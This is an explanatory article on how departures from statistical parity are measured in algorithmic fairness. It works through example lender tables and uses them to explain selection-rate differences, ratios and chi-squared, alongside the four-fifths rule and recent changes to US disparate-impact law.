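# Fairness criteria and fairness measures: how departures from statistical parity are quantified

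## What is the difference between a fairness criterion and a fairness measure?

A *fairness criterion* is a condition that a decision system either meets or fails, and a *fairness measure* is a number for how far the system is from meeting a given criterion. Researchers use both in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated systems treat different groups of people when they make or inform decisions about who gets a loan, who gets a job interview or who waits for trial in jail. They usually start from a record of decisions, split the people in it by sex, race or some other characteristic, and compare how the groups fared. For example, a criterion might require that the groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. If the rates are ten percentage points apart, the system fails that criterion, and the ten-point difference measures how far it is from meeting it.

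Ŷ is the system's decision, or the prediction behind it, with 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable. S is the sensitive characteristic, which here puts each person in group 1 or group 0. Y is the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. Y is sometimes unknown, because when a lender refuses someone a loan, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid it. X is all other information available to the system, such as income or employment history.

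The table below records every decision made by an invented lender with 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two groups. Because the record is complete, shares of people are equal to probabilities. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision.

| Table A | Favourable (Ŷ = 1) | Unfavourable (Ŷ = 0) | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 50% |
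| Group 0 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 40% |
| Everyone | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 45% |

### Independence and statistical parity

Two variables are statistically independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other where they were. If decisions are independent of group, then someone who learns which group an applicant belongs to is no better placed to guess how the application went. As a formula:

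Pr[Ŷ, S] = Pr[Ŷ] · Pr[S]

*Statistical parity*, often called demographic parity or independence, is the criterion that the decision is independent of the group, written Ŷ ⫫ S. This means that for every combination of decision and group, the share of people in that combination equals the share who got that decision multiplied by the share who belong to that group. Table A does not meet this criterion. Of all applicants, 45% got a loan and 50% belong to group 1, so under independence 22.5% of applicants would be in group 1 and have a loan. The actual share is 25%.

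For yes-or-no decisions the formula comes down to something simpler. Take the cell for group 1 and a favourable decision, and divide both sides by Pr[S = 1]. The left side becomes group 1's selection rate and the right side becomes the selection rate of everyone together. The same division for group 0 shows that its selection rate also equals the overall rate. Independence therefore forces the two selection rates to be equal:

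Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 0] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 1]

The converse also holds. If both groups have selection rate r, then the overall rate is r, the refusal rate is 1 − r in each group, and all four cells obey the product rule. So with two possible decisions, equal selection rates and independence are the same condition. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) starts from equal selection rates for this reason, then moves to full independence for predictions with more than two possible values.

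Dividing by Pr[Ŷ = 1] instead gives a third reading, in which each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the people considered. In Table A, group 1 makes up half of the applicants and about 56% of the successful ones. The US Supreme Court used a comparison of this kind in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), which Kamishima (2026), in *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning*, links to statistical parity. The Court held that the racial mix of the district's teachers should be compared with that of qualified teachers in the relevant labour market, not that of the general population. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) derives an equivalence between statistical parity and "Demographic Population Representativity", which some legal frameworks recommend.

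Statistical parity and its measures don't use the actual outcome Y. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) counts this as a shortcoming, because Y may itself correlate with group membership, and two other common criteria, equalized odds and sufficiency, do use Y. Meeting a criterion is also different from being fair. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, observes that people who audit a system for bias typically treat a criterion as necessary for fairness, while people who train a system under a fairness constraint treat it as sufficient. He argues that the main problems with these criteria come from misunderstanding what they are. Whether a system meets statistical parity depends only on Ŷ and S, so anyone can check it without first deciding how the criterion relates to fairness.

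### Kamishima's distinction

The explicit distinction between criteria and measures comes from *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (Kamishima, 2023), a short paper whose main aim is to restate the principle of treating like cases alike in terms of independence. In this paper, a criterion is a condition expressed in terms of independence, and measures "quantify how exactly the criteria are satisfied".

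Statistical parity is the criterion Ŷ ⫫ S, meaning that the decision Ŷ is independent of the group S. Kamishima lists three examples of measures for it: the chi-squared statistic, which compares the counts in a table with the counts that independence would produce; mutual information, which is the average amount that knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group; and a "balanced error ratio", which depends on how often guesses of a person's group would be wrong. These measures come from different areas of statistics and have different units, but they all quantify departures from the same criterion. One criterion can have any number of measures, and a figure such as 0.1 can be interpreted only when its criterion is stated.

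Six years earlier, Menon and Williamson (2017) made nearly the same distinction using different terms in *The cost of fairness in classification*. They use "perfect fairness" for the exact conditions, with statistical parity as the leading example, and "approximate fairness" for numbers that measure how fair a classifier is. Their two examples of such numbers are the ratio and the difference of the groups' selection rates. Pairing the terms this way helps connect each number to the condition it came from, since the ratio and the difference are both calculated from the two probabilities that parity requires to be equal. But unlike Kamishima's "measure", the term "approximate fairness" is slightly misleading, because it suggests that a system is nearly fair when the same numbers apply equally well to a system that is very unfair.

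Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, use the term "violation" instead. Statistical parity, equalized odds and a relative of equalized odds are all independence conditions, so any standard measure of statistical dependence can quantify how badly a model violates them. They train a model by minimising its prediction error plus λ times the violation, where λ is a weight that sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A pass-or-fail criterion would be of little use in that sum, because a model with selection rates forty points apart and a model with rates one point apart both fail statistical parity, and the shared result gives no direction for reducing the gap.

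Much of the literature does not distinguish between the words "criterion" and "measure". *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) introduces demographic parity, in one sentence, as both the simplest criterion to state and the most natural measure to strive for. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* calls statistical parity a "formal measure" and the Calders-Verwer score, another name for the difference in selection rates, a "related fairness measure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses equalized odds as one of several competing "measures", though it also writes of satisfying them, which makes sense only if they are conditions. *Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide for the software library Fairlearn, also lists demographic parity under "metrics". The library's code is clearer, with one function that returns the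 difference between the highest and lowest selection rates and another that returns their ratio. The guide explains which value of each corresponds to parity.

A system satisfies a criterion but gets a score, such as 0.1, on a measure, so the verb usually shows which is meant. Using the two words interchangeably is harmless most of the time, but it can confuse readers when someone wants to criticize one and keep the other. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) opens its abstract by calling demographic parity "the most widely recognized measure of group fairness". It then argues that the standard measures of demographic parity, written ΔDP, are defective, and has to add that this is no objection to demographic parity itself. That clarification would hardly be necessary if the paper called demographic parity a criterion and ΔDP a measure.

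### What a number needs in order to measure a criterion

Han and colleagues first ask that a measure be zero if and only if parity holds. Otherwise, a system that meets the criterion could score above zero, or one that fails it could score zero. A measure can use a different value, such as 1 for a ratio of selection rates, as long as that value is fixed in advance and the measure takes it exactly when the condition holds.

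To measure departures from statistical parity, a number needs a fixed value at parity, intermediate values, and a direction, so that moving away from the fixed value means moving away from parity. A number defined as 0 when parity holds and 1 when it does not has the fixed value but adds nothing to the criterion. Direction is easy to get wrong with signed numbers. In Table A, group 1's selection rate minus group 0's is +0.10. If the lender reversed every decision, the difference would be −0.10. Treating lower values as fairer would rank the reversed lender above one with equal rates, although the reversed lender has the same gap as the original in the other direction. Menon and Williamson avoid this by scoring each classifier together with its opposite and keeping the less fair of the two results. For a plain difference, it is enough to drop the sign.

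Han and colleagues set an even stronger requirement, that a measure keep its value when an invertible function is applied to all the scores. This is reasonable if the scale is arbitrary, but less clearly so when the scores are probabilities that people will act on, since a gap between 0.50 and 0.51 then means something different from a gap between 0.1 and 0.9. They propose two new measures and prove the property for only one of them.

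The more basic requirement, the fixed value, rules out a commonly used number, the difference in average scores. Suppose a system gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and leaves the decision for later. Everyone in group 1 scores 0.5. In group 0, half the people score 0 and the other half score 1. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so the difference is zero. Yet the scores depend on group so strongly that anyone who sees a person's score knows their group for certain, because 0.5 means group 1 and anything else means group 0.

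The dependence affects selection rates once someone applies a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 selects all of group 1 and half of group 0, while a cut-off of 0.6 selects nobody from group 1 and still half of group 0. No cut-off between 0 and 1 gives equal selection rates, and raising it past 0.5 reverses which group has the higher rate.

Han and colleagues give a milder example in which the two groups again have the same average score. All six people in one group score 0.5, while in the other group four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. They also found that a trained model can give two groups similar average scores while the distributions still differ substantially. On the Adult data, a standard collection of census records for predicting income, an ordinary neural network produced average scores for men and women that were 25.9 percentage points apart. Adding a fairness penalty to the training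 cut this gap by 95%, to 1.3 points. The area between the two groups' score distributions, which is one of their new measures, fell much less, from 98.6% to 80.6% on a scale that ends at 200%.

Their other new measure is the gap in selection rates, averaged over all possible cut-offs. In the example with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, that gap is one half at every cut-off, so the measure is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The area between the distributions, adapted to discrete scores, is 2, its maximum, because the groups have no score in common. Both measures are above zero, so both detect the dependence that comparing averages does not.

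This problem does not arise in Table A, where the only values are 0 and 1. The average is then the selection rate, which determines the full distribution of decisions within a group, so equal averages guarantee independence. This holds for the decisions but not for the scores behind them, and only for the scores is it true that a zero gap in selection rates is insufficient for parity, as Han and colleagues write at one point. In an example of theirs, one group scores 0.35 and 0.55 and the other 0.45 and 0.65. A cut-off of 0.5 selects one person from each group, while a cut-off of 0.6 selects nobody from the first and one person from the second, so the gap rises from zero to 0.5. The decisions at the 0.5 cut-off satisfy statistical parity, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, but this does not show that decisions at another cut-off would. That is a serious concern for a university whose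 number of places changes every year, and a much smaller one for a lender whose cut-off is fixed.

*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* separates a "strong" form of demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group, from a "weak" form, which requires only that the averages agree. The strong form implies the weak one, but not the reverse. The difference in average scores is a good measure of the weak form, since it is zero when the averages agree and its absolute value grows as they differ more. It is misleading when people report it as a measure of the strong form. The two forms are easy to confuse. Fairlearn defines demographic parity for numerical predictions as full independence, but a few lines later offers comparing the average predicted value across groups as "another way to think of" it.

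Covariance, an older and very common statistic, has the same limitation. With two groups, the covariance between score and group equals the difference in average scores multiplied by Pr[S = 0] · Pr[S = 1], so it is zero exactly when the averages are equal. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn say this is why several methods came to use measures that detect any kind of dependence, such as mutual information. The shift predates machine learning research on fairness. According to Kamishima, fairness studies up to the 1970s used correlation, and more recent ones use independence.

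### Tolerances

Exact statistical parity is an impractical standard for real records. If a lender has 500 applicants in one group and 499 in the other, the two selection rates can be equal only if it approves everybody or nobody, because 500 and 499 have no common factor greater than 1. Any other set of decisions violates statistical parity, even if the lender was scrupulous and the rates differ by only a fraction of a percentage point.

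The usual remedy is a *tolerance*, a cut-off on a measure that turns it back into a yes-or-no condition. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) builds it into the definition. A system has "ε statistical parity" if, for each possible decision, the groups' probabilities of receiving it differ by at most ε:

|Pr[Ŷ = ŷ | S = 0] − Pr[Ŷ = ŷ | S = 1]| ≤ ε

Setting ε to zero gives the original criterion. Table A fails when ε is 0.05 and passes when it is 0.15. Either way, the result is still only a yes or no, and it doesn't show how large the difference in rates is. With a tolerance of 0.05, a lender whose rates differ by six percentage points fails, and so does one whose rates differ by sixty.

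The definition of independence doesn't determine ε, so someone has to choose it for reasons outside the mathematics. The best-known tolerance, that the lower selection rate be at least 0.8 of the higher, began as a rule of thumb in American employment law, where falling short of it is only preliminary evidence of discrimination. Programmers now apply it to models of all kinds. Fairlearn calls this wrong in many scenarios and warns that it may give "an unjustified feeling of legal invulnerability". Even in hiring, official support for such rules of thumb can change. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal, for review, to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

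When a criterion allows some departure from statistical parity, the choice of measure matters as well as the threshold. For example, "a difference of at most 0.05" and "a ratio of at least 0.8" are separate conditions, and a system can meet one and fail the other. The choice of measure doesn't affect whether a system satisfies exact parity, because every sound measure has a fixed value that it takes exactly when Ŷ ⫫ S.

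### A second lender

Suppose now that another lender also receives 500 applications from each group but has far less money to lend.

| Table B | Favourable (Ŷ = 1) | Unfavourable (Ŷ = 0) | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30 | 470 | 500 | 6% |
| Group 0 | 10 | 490 | 500 | 2% |
| Everyone | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |

Tables A and B both violate statistical parity. In Table A, group 1 received 50 more loans than group 0, out of 450 in total. In Table B, the difference is only 20 loans, but there were just 40 in total, and 30 of them went to group 1. The criterion can't be used to tell which lender is further from parity, because it classifies both simply as failing.

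## What do differences and ratios of selection rates measure?

Statistical parity requires two selection rates to be equal, so the simplest measures of departure from it subtract one rate from the other or divide one by the other. Here p₁ is group 1's selection rate, Pr[Ŷ = 1 | S = 1], and p₀ is group 0's. Group 1 is the favoured group in both tables, with p₁ and p₀ equal to 0.50 and 0.40 in Table A and 0.06 and 0.02 in Table B. The lender in Table A is further from parity when measured by the difference, but the lender in Table B is further from it when measured by the ratio.

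### The mean difference

The *mean difference* is the selection rate of the favoured group minus that of the other group:

mean difference = p₁ − p₀

The difference in selection rates is zero at parity, 0.10 for Table A and 0.04 for Table B. It is called the Calders-Verwer score, after two researchers who used it in 2010. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes it as the most popular measure in early work on the subject.

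The mean difference multiplied by the size of group 0 is the number of extra loans that group 0 would have received at group 1's rate, which is 50 from the first lender and 20 from the second.

The mean difference also gives the odds in a contest between two applicants, one drawn at random from each group. If only one of them got a loan, that person wins. If they got the same decision, a coin toss decides the winner. Group 1's applicant wins 55% of the time in Table A and 52% in Table B. Žliobaitė points out that for yes-or-no decisions this probability equals one half plus half the mean difference, which also relates the mean difference to balanced error.

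The difference in selection rates is four percentage points whether the rates are 48% and 52% or, as in Table B, 2% and 6%. But the favoured group's chances are about 8% better in the first case and three times as good in the second. Someone who cares about relative chances needs a different measure, such as the ratio of the rates.

### Ratios of rates and of odds

The *impact ratio* is the selection rate of the disfavoured group divided by that of the favoured group:

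impact ratio = p₀ / p₁

The impact ratio equals 1 at parity and falls to 0 when nobody in the disfavoured group is successful. It is 0.80 in Table A and 0.33 in Table B, so a group 0 applicant is four-fifths as likely to succeed as a group 1 applicant with the first lender and a third as likely with the second.

A related measure, the elift ratio, divides a group's selection rate by everyone's selection rate. For group 1, this gives 0.50 / 0.45, or about 1.11, in Table A and 0.06 / 0.04, or 1.5, in Table B. The ratio also equals the actual share of people who are both in the group and selected, divided by the share expected from the product rule for independence. For group 1 in Table A, this is 25% / 22.5%, which is again about 1.11.

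The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds of getting a loan are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and a 40% chance gives odds of two-thirds.

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The odds ratio is 1.5 for Table A and about 3.1 for Table B. Parity is again 1, but here a larger number means a larger departure, because the favoured group's odds are in the numerator. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. In Table A, group 1's odds of getting a loan are 50% higher than group 0's, but its probability is only 25% higher. In Table B, the odds ratio nearly matches the ratio of probabilities, which is 3, because so few people get loans that the odds and the probability are almost the same.

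Žliobaitė attributes the odds ratio's popularity to its convenient relation with logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. The model adds up contributions from a person's characteristics to get the logarithm of the odds. Raising e to the power of the contribution for group membership therefore gives an odds ratio between the groups. If the model also includes income, this ratio compares people with the same income, so an analyst can use it to check whether income accounts for the gap.

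### The normalized difference

The second lender made only 40 loans, so its mean difference could never have been large. If it had given all 40 to group 1, the selection rates would have been 8% and 0%. Žliobaitė's *normalized difference* divides the actual mean difference by the largest one possible at the same overall selection rate:

normalized difference = (p₁ − p₀) / d_max

d_max = min( Pr[Ŷ = 1] / Pr[S = 1], Pr[Ŷ = 0] / Pr[S = 0] )

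The first term in d_max covers lenders with too few loans for everyone in group 1. In the worst case, group 1 gets all the loans, and its selection rate is the number of loans divided by the size of the group. The second term covers lenders with more than enough loans for group 1. With 700 loans, the worst case gives 500 to group 1 and the other 200 to group 0, for rates of 100% and 40%. The gap of 60 percentage points equals the 300 rejections divided by the 500 people in group 0.

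For Table B, d_max is 0.08, and the normalized difference is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.50. The difference between the groups is therefore half the largest possible at the lender's overall selection rate. For Table A, d_max is 0.90 and the normalized difference is about 0.11.

This adjustment can overstate the disparity when there are very few favourable decisions. If a lender makes only one loan, the normalized difference is 1, its maximum, whichever group the borrower belongs to. The impact ratio is 0 and the odds ratio is infinite. Only the mean difference, at 0.002, reflects how few loans the lender made.

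### Selections and rejections

All of these figures are based on loans granted, but an analyst could use rejections instead, since each applicant gets either a loan or a rejection. The first lender rejected 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.83. The second rejected 94% of group 1 and 98% of group 0, for a ratio of 0.96.

| Measure | Value at parity | Table A | Table B |
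|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Impact ratio (selections) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Normalized difference | 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The second lender is much further from parity than the first by the ratio of selection rates but much closer by the ratio of rejection rates, even though both ratios are calculated from the same decisions. This happens because a four-point gap is large relative to a selection rate of 6% but small relative to a rejection rate of 98%.

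The other measures don't have this problem. A rejection rate is 1 minus a selection rate, so the gap between the groups is the same size for both rates, and so is the largest possible gap. The odds ratio also stays the same, as long as the group with the higher rate is always in the numerator. It equals the ratio of selection rates times the ratio of rejection rates, each with the higher rate in the numerator, which gives 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 for Table A and 3 × 1.04 = 3.1 for Table B.

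The choice matters most when nearly everyone gets the favourable decision. Suppose a third lender has 500 applicants from each group and rejects only 40 in total, 10 from group 1 and 30 from group 0. Members of group 0 are three times as likely to be rejected, yet the selection rates are 98% and 94% and the impact ratio is 0.96. Even if all 40 rejections fell on group 0, the impact ratio would be 0.92, so a lender that rejects so few applicants from groups of equal size can't get a bad impact ratio.

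Menon and Williamson account for reversed decisions by taking the lower of a classifier's score and its opposite's, but this doesn't help with the third lender. Their ratio always has the same group's rate in the numerator, so the lender scores 0.96 and its opposite scores 3, and the lower score is still 0.96. Inverting any ratio above 1 before comparing would turn the 3 into 0.33 and reveal the disparity.

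There is no mathematical reason to compare rates of favorable outcomes rather than unfavorable ones. For a scarce benefit such as a scholarship, it seems natural to compare the chances of getting it. When most people are released before trial and a few are jailed, the chance of jail matters more, and an impact ratio based on release rates would hide most of the disparity.

### What selection rates leave out

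None of these measures uses X, the applicants' other features. Suppose the first lender looked only at income, approving 70% of high earners and 20% of low earners in both groups. If group 1 had 300 high earners and 200 low earners, it would receive 210 + 40 = 250 loans. If group 0 had 200 high earners and 300 low earners, it would receive 140 + 60 = 200 loans, and both totals would match Table A.

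Žliobaitė describes a measure for such cases, the unexplained difference, which subtracts from the mean difference whatever part a legitimate characteristic accounts for. In this example the higher share of high earners in group 1 accounts for all ten points:

0.7 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.10

The unexplained difference is zero, but the lender still violates statistical parity by ten points, because parity requires equal rates whatever the reason for the difference. Whether income is a legitimate reason is a separate question, and it is hard to answer if the income gap itself comes from discrimination. Žliobaitė therefore treats measures of raw rates mainly as building blocks for other measures and advises against relying on them alone.

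### The four-fifths rule

American regulators set a tolerance for the impact ratio long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers practices that seem neutral but disadvantage one group more than others, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants.

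In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above that threshold (EEOC, 2024).

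The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the highest gives impact ratios of 85%, 80% and 75%, and only the 75% ratio indicates adverse impact. A ratio of exactly 80% passes, so Table A would pass too, though it would fail with 199 loans to group 0 instead of 200. Table B fails by a wide margin. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the mean difference instead, Table B would pass and Table A would fail.

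According to the same document, the rule is meant to keep enforcement agencies' attention on serious discrepancies and is "not intended as a legal definition." The regulations allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. If an employer hires three of 50 people from one group and one of 50 from the other, the impact ratio is 0.33, as in Table B. If one of the three jobs had gone to someone in the other group instead, the ratio would have been 1.

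The guidelines cover dismissals as well as hiring, and the impact ratio for dismissals also depends on which outcome is compared. If an employer lays off 6% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 0.96 for retention rates and 0.33 for layoff rates.

An employer that fails the rule hasn't necessarily broken the law. Under the guidelines, an employer can keep a test with an adverse impact by showing that it is valid, for example, that its scores predict job performance. In court, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The impact ratio is mainly relevant to the plaintiff's first step, and even there it doesn't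 identify which practice caused the gap.

Computer scientists have often overlooked this. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that the field took one part of disparate-impact law, turned it into "the disparate impact metric" and built it into popular software toolkits. They say the metric implies something about what is permitted or required that the original rule did not. Other papers support their criticism. Menon and Williamson call the ratio of selection rates the "disparate impact factor", and Žliobaitė writes that US courts deem decisions discriminatory when the ratio is below 80%, which contradicts the agencies' own account of their rule. The impact ratio is still a sound measure of departure from statistical parity, but it is a mistake to treat its name and best-known cut-off as a legal test.

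### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 of 2021 in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, including the impact ratios.

Neither the law nor the rules that the city adopted in 2023 set a minimum impact ratio. An employer that published a ratio of 0.33 would have met the audit requirement, but one that published nothing would have violated it, even if its tool had a ratio of 1. The city left applicants, journalists and other regulators to decide how to interpret the ratios. A low ratio could still help someone bring a discrimination claim under other laws.

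The city's rules were stricter than the federal guidelines in requiring ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. The EEOC's 1979 answers say that employers have no obligation to compare such subgroups. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules replaced the selection rate with the share of a group scoring above the median. Equal shares above one cut-off don't guarantee equal shares above another, so groups with equal shares above the median may have unequal shares in the top 5%, from which an employer might hire.

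### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) explained how existing law on adverse impact might apply to hiring tools that use artificial intelligence. Federal policy has since reversed. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which seeks to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

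Other agencies followed. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

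On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the hiring guidelines are unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the guidelines contemplate liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make race-based decisions. It reads disparate-impact law as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, for which statistics can still be one piece of evidence.

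The guidelines let an employer keep a test with any impact ratio if it can validate the test. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that validation is too onerous, with 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study, and that employers therefore have an incentive to adjust their numbers instead. This criticism concerns what happens after an employer fails the four-fifths rule, so it would apply equally to a tolerance on the mean difference.

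The federal personnel office, OPM, responded by removing references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC's pending proposal to rescind its guidelines goes further. The agency projected in its 2026 agenda that a final rule would come in November and take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. The EEOC says the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a week after the Justice Department's opinion.

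Title VII has not changed. Congress added disparate impact to it in 1991, and only Congress can remove it, though courts may adopt the Justice Department's narrower reading. Crowell & Moring note that the Department's opinion lacks the force of law, and an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. The EEOC (2026) notes that it can issue binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so its four-fifths rule never bound the courts. An applicant rejected by a hiring system with an impact ratio of 0.33 can therefore still sue, but can no longer expect the EEOC to investigate on that basis.

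## Does chi-squared measure unfairness or only the evidence for it?

The chi-squared statistic reflects both the unfairness and the evidence for it. It grows with the distance from statistical parity and with the number of cases, so a large value can come from a large violation or from a small violation in a lot of data. Authors therefore classify it differently. Kamishima lists it among the measures of departure from parity, whereas Žliobaitė puts it with the statistical tests, which indicate whether discrimination is present but not how much. Dividing the statistic by the number of cases gives a measure of the violation alone, and researchers now train models to keep that measure low.

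### Calculating the statistic

The calculation for Table A starts with the counts that parity would produce. Of all applicants, 45% got a loan, so under parity 225 of the 500 people in each group would have got one and 275 would not. The actual counts differ from these by 25 in every cell. Chi-squared is the sum of the squared gaps, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

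| Table A | Observed | Expected | Gap | Gap² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, favourable | 250 | 225 | +25 | 2.78 |
| Group 1, unfavourable | 250 | 275 | −25 | 2.27 |
| Group 0, favourable | 200 | 225 | −25 | 2.78 |
| Group 0, unfavourable | 300 | 275 | +25 | 2.27 |
| Sum | | | | 10.10 |

Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, so the sum is zero only if every gap is zero. Dividing by the expected count gives a gap more weight where few cases were expected. In Table B, parity would produce 20 loans and 480 refusals in each group, and every gap is 10. The two loan cells contribute 5 each and the two refusal cells about 0.2 each, for a total of 10.42. Chi-squared is therefore almost the same for the two lenders, even though the first has the larger mean difference and the second the worse impact ratio.

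Statisticians mostly use chi-squared to judge whether chance could explain a gap. If a lender handed out loans by lottery, the two groups' selection rates would still rarely match exactly, so chi-squared would usually be a little above zero. In a two-by-two table, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. (Such a table has one "degree of freedom", because once the totals are fixed, the count in one cell determines the other three.) Both lenders' values are well above 3.84, and a lottery would produce values that high less than 0.2% of the time. Both gaps are therefore statistically significant by the usual 5% convention.

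The tables include every decision, so the difference between 50% and 40% shows, without this test, that the two records violate statistical parity. It is still uncertain whether the procedure behind the decisions would produce a similar gap among the next 1,000 applicants.

### Sweeney's study of online ads

Kamishima's example of chi-squared in fairness research is Latanya Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). A Google search for Sweeney's name brought up an ad suggesting an arrest record, but the advertiser, a public records seller called Instant Checkmate, had none under that name. Sweeney tested whether ads like this appeared more often for names associated with Black people.

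She took most of her 63 first names from two earlier studies, which had used birth records to identify names given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies. The ads appeared only for the full names of real people, so she also needed last names. She found some by searching Google for each first name with a degree such as PhD or MBA, and others through PeekYou, a website that ranks people by their online presence. This gave her 2,184 full names. Where she could find a photograph, she checked whether the person's apparent race matched the one associated with the first name. It did for 88% of the Black-identifying names and 96% of the white-identifying ones. In September and October 2012 she searched for every full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, which also carried Google ads, and cleared the browser's cache and cookies before each search.

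On Reuters.com she recorded 1,126 Instant Checkmate ads. The word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the 488 ads for Black-identifying names (60%) and in 308 of the 638 ads for white-identifying names (48%). If the wording were independent of the type of name, about 260 of the 488 ads would be expected to contain the word, and a chi-squared at least as large as the observed 14.32 would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

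Sweeney also gives an impact ratio of 77% and notes that this would fail the four-fifths rule if the ads were an employment matter. She treated an ad without the word "arrest" as the favourable outcome and divided the rounded shares, 40% by 52%. The unrounded counts give 78%. Comparing the shares of ads that did contain the word would have given a ratio of 81%, just above the threshold. Chi-squared is 14.32 either way, because it uses all four cells of the table.

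A chi-squared of 14.32 is strong evidence against chance, but it doesn't identify the cause. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more "arrest" ads for Black-identifying names. Or it might have supplied the same ads for all names, and Google's software, which learns to favour the wording that gets the most clicks, might have shown "arrest" ads more often for Black-identifying names because people clicked on them more. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it assigned ad text by last name, not first name.

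The calculation also treats the 1,126 ads as independent cases, which is doubtful. They came from only about 60 first names, and some names had strong patterns. For example, "Dustin" is a white-identifying name, but 81% of the ads for Dustins mentioned arrest. If ads for the same first name tend to be alike, the data contain less evidence than 1,126 unrelated ads would, and chance is a somewhat better explanation than the published figure implies.

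### How the number of cases affects chi-squared

For a two-by-two table, chi-squared is the number of cases, N, multiplied by a quantity called *phi-squared*, which depends only on the shares of people in each cell:

χ² = N · φ²

Phi-squared is 0.0101 for Table A. If the first lender had received only 200 applications, 100 from each group, and still approved 50% and 40% of them, chi-squared would have been 2.02, which is not significant. With 100,000 applications, it would have been 1,010. If chi-squared measured unfairness, a lender with 100,000 applications would be 500 times as unfair as one with 200, even though their selection rates are identical.

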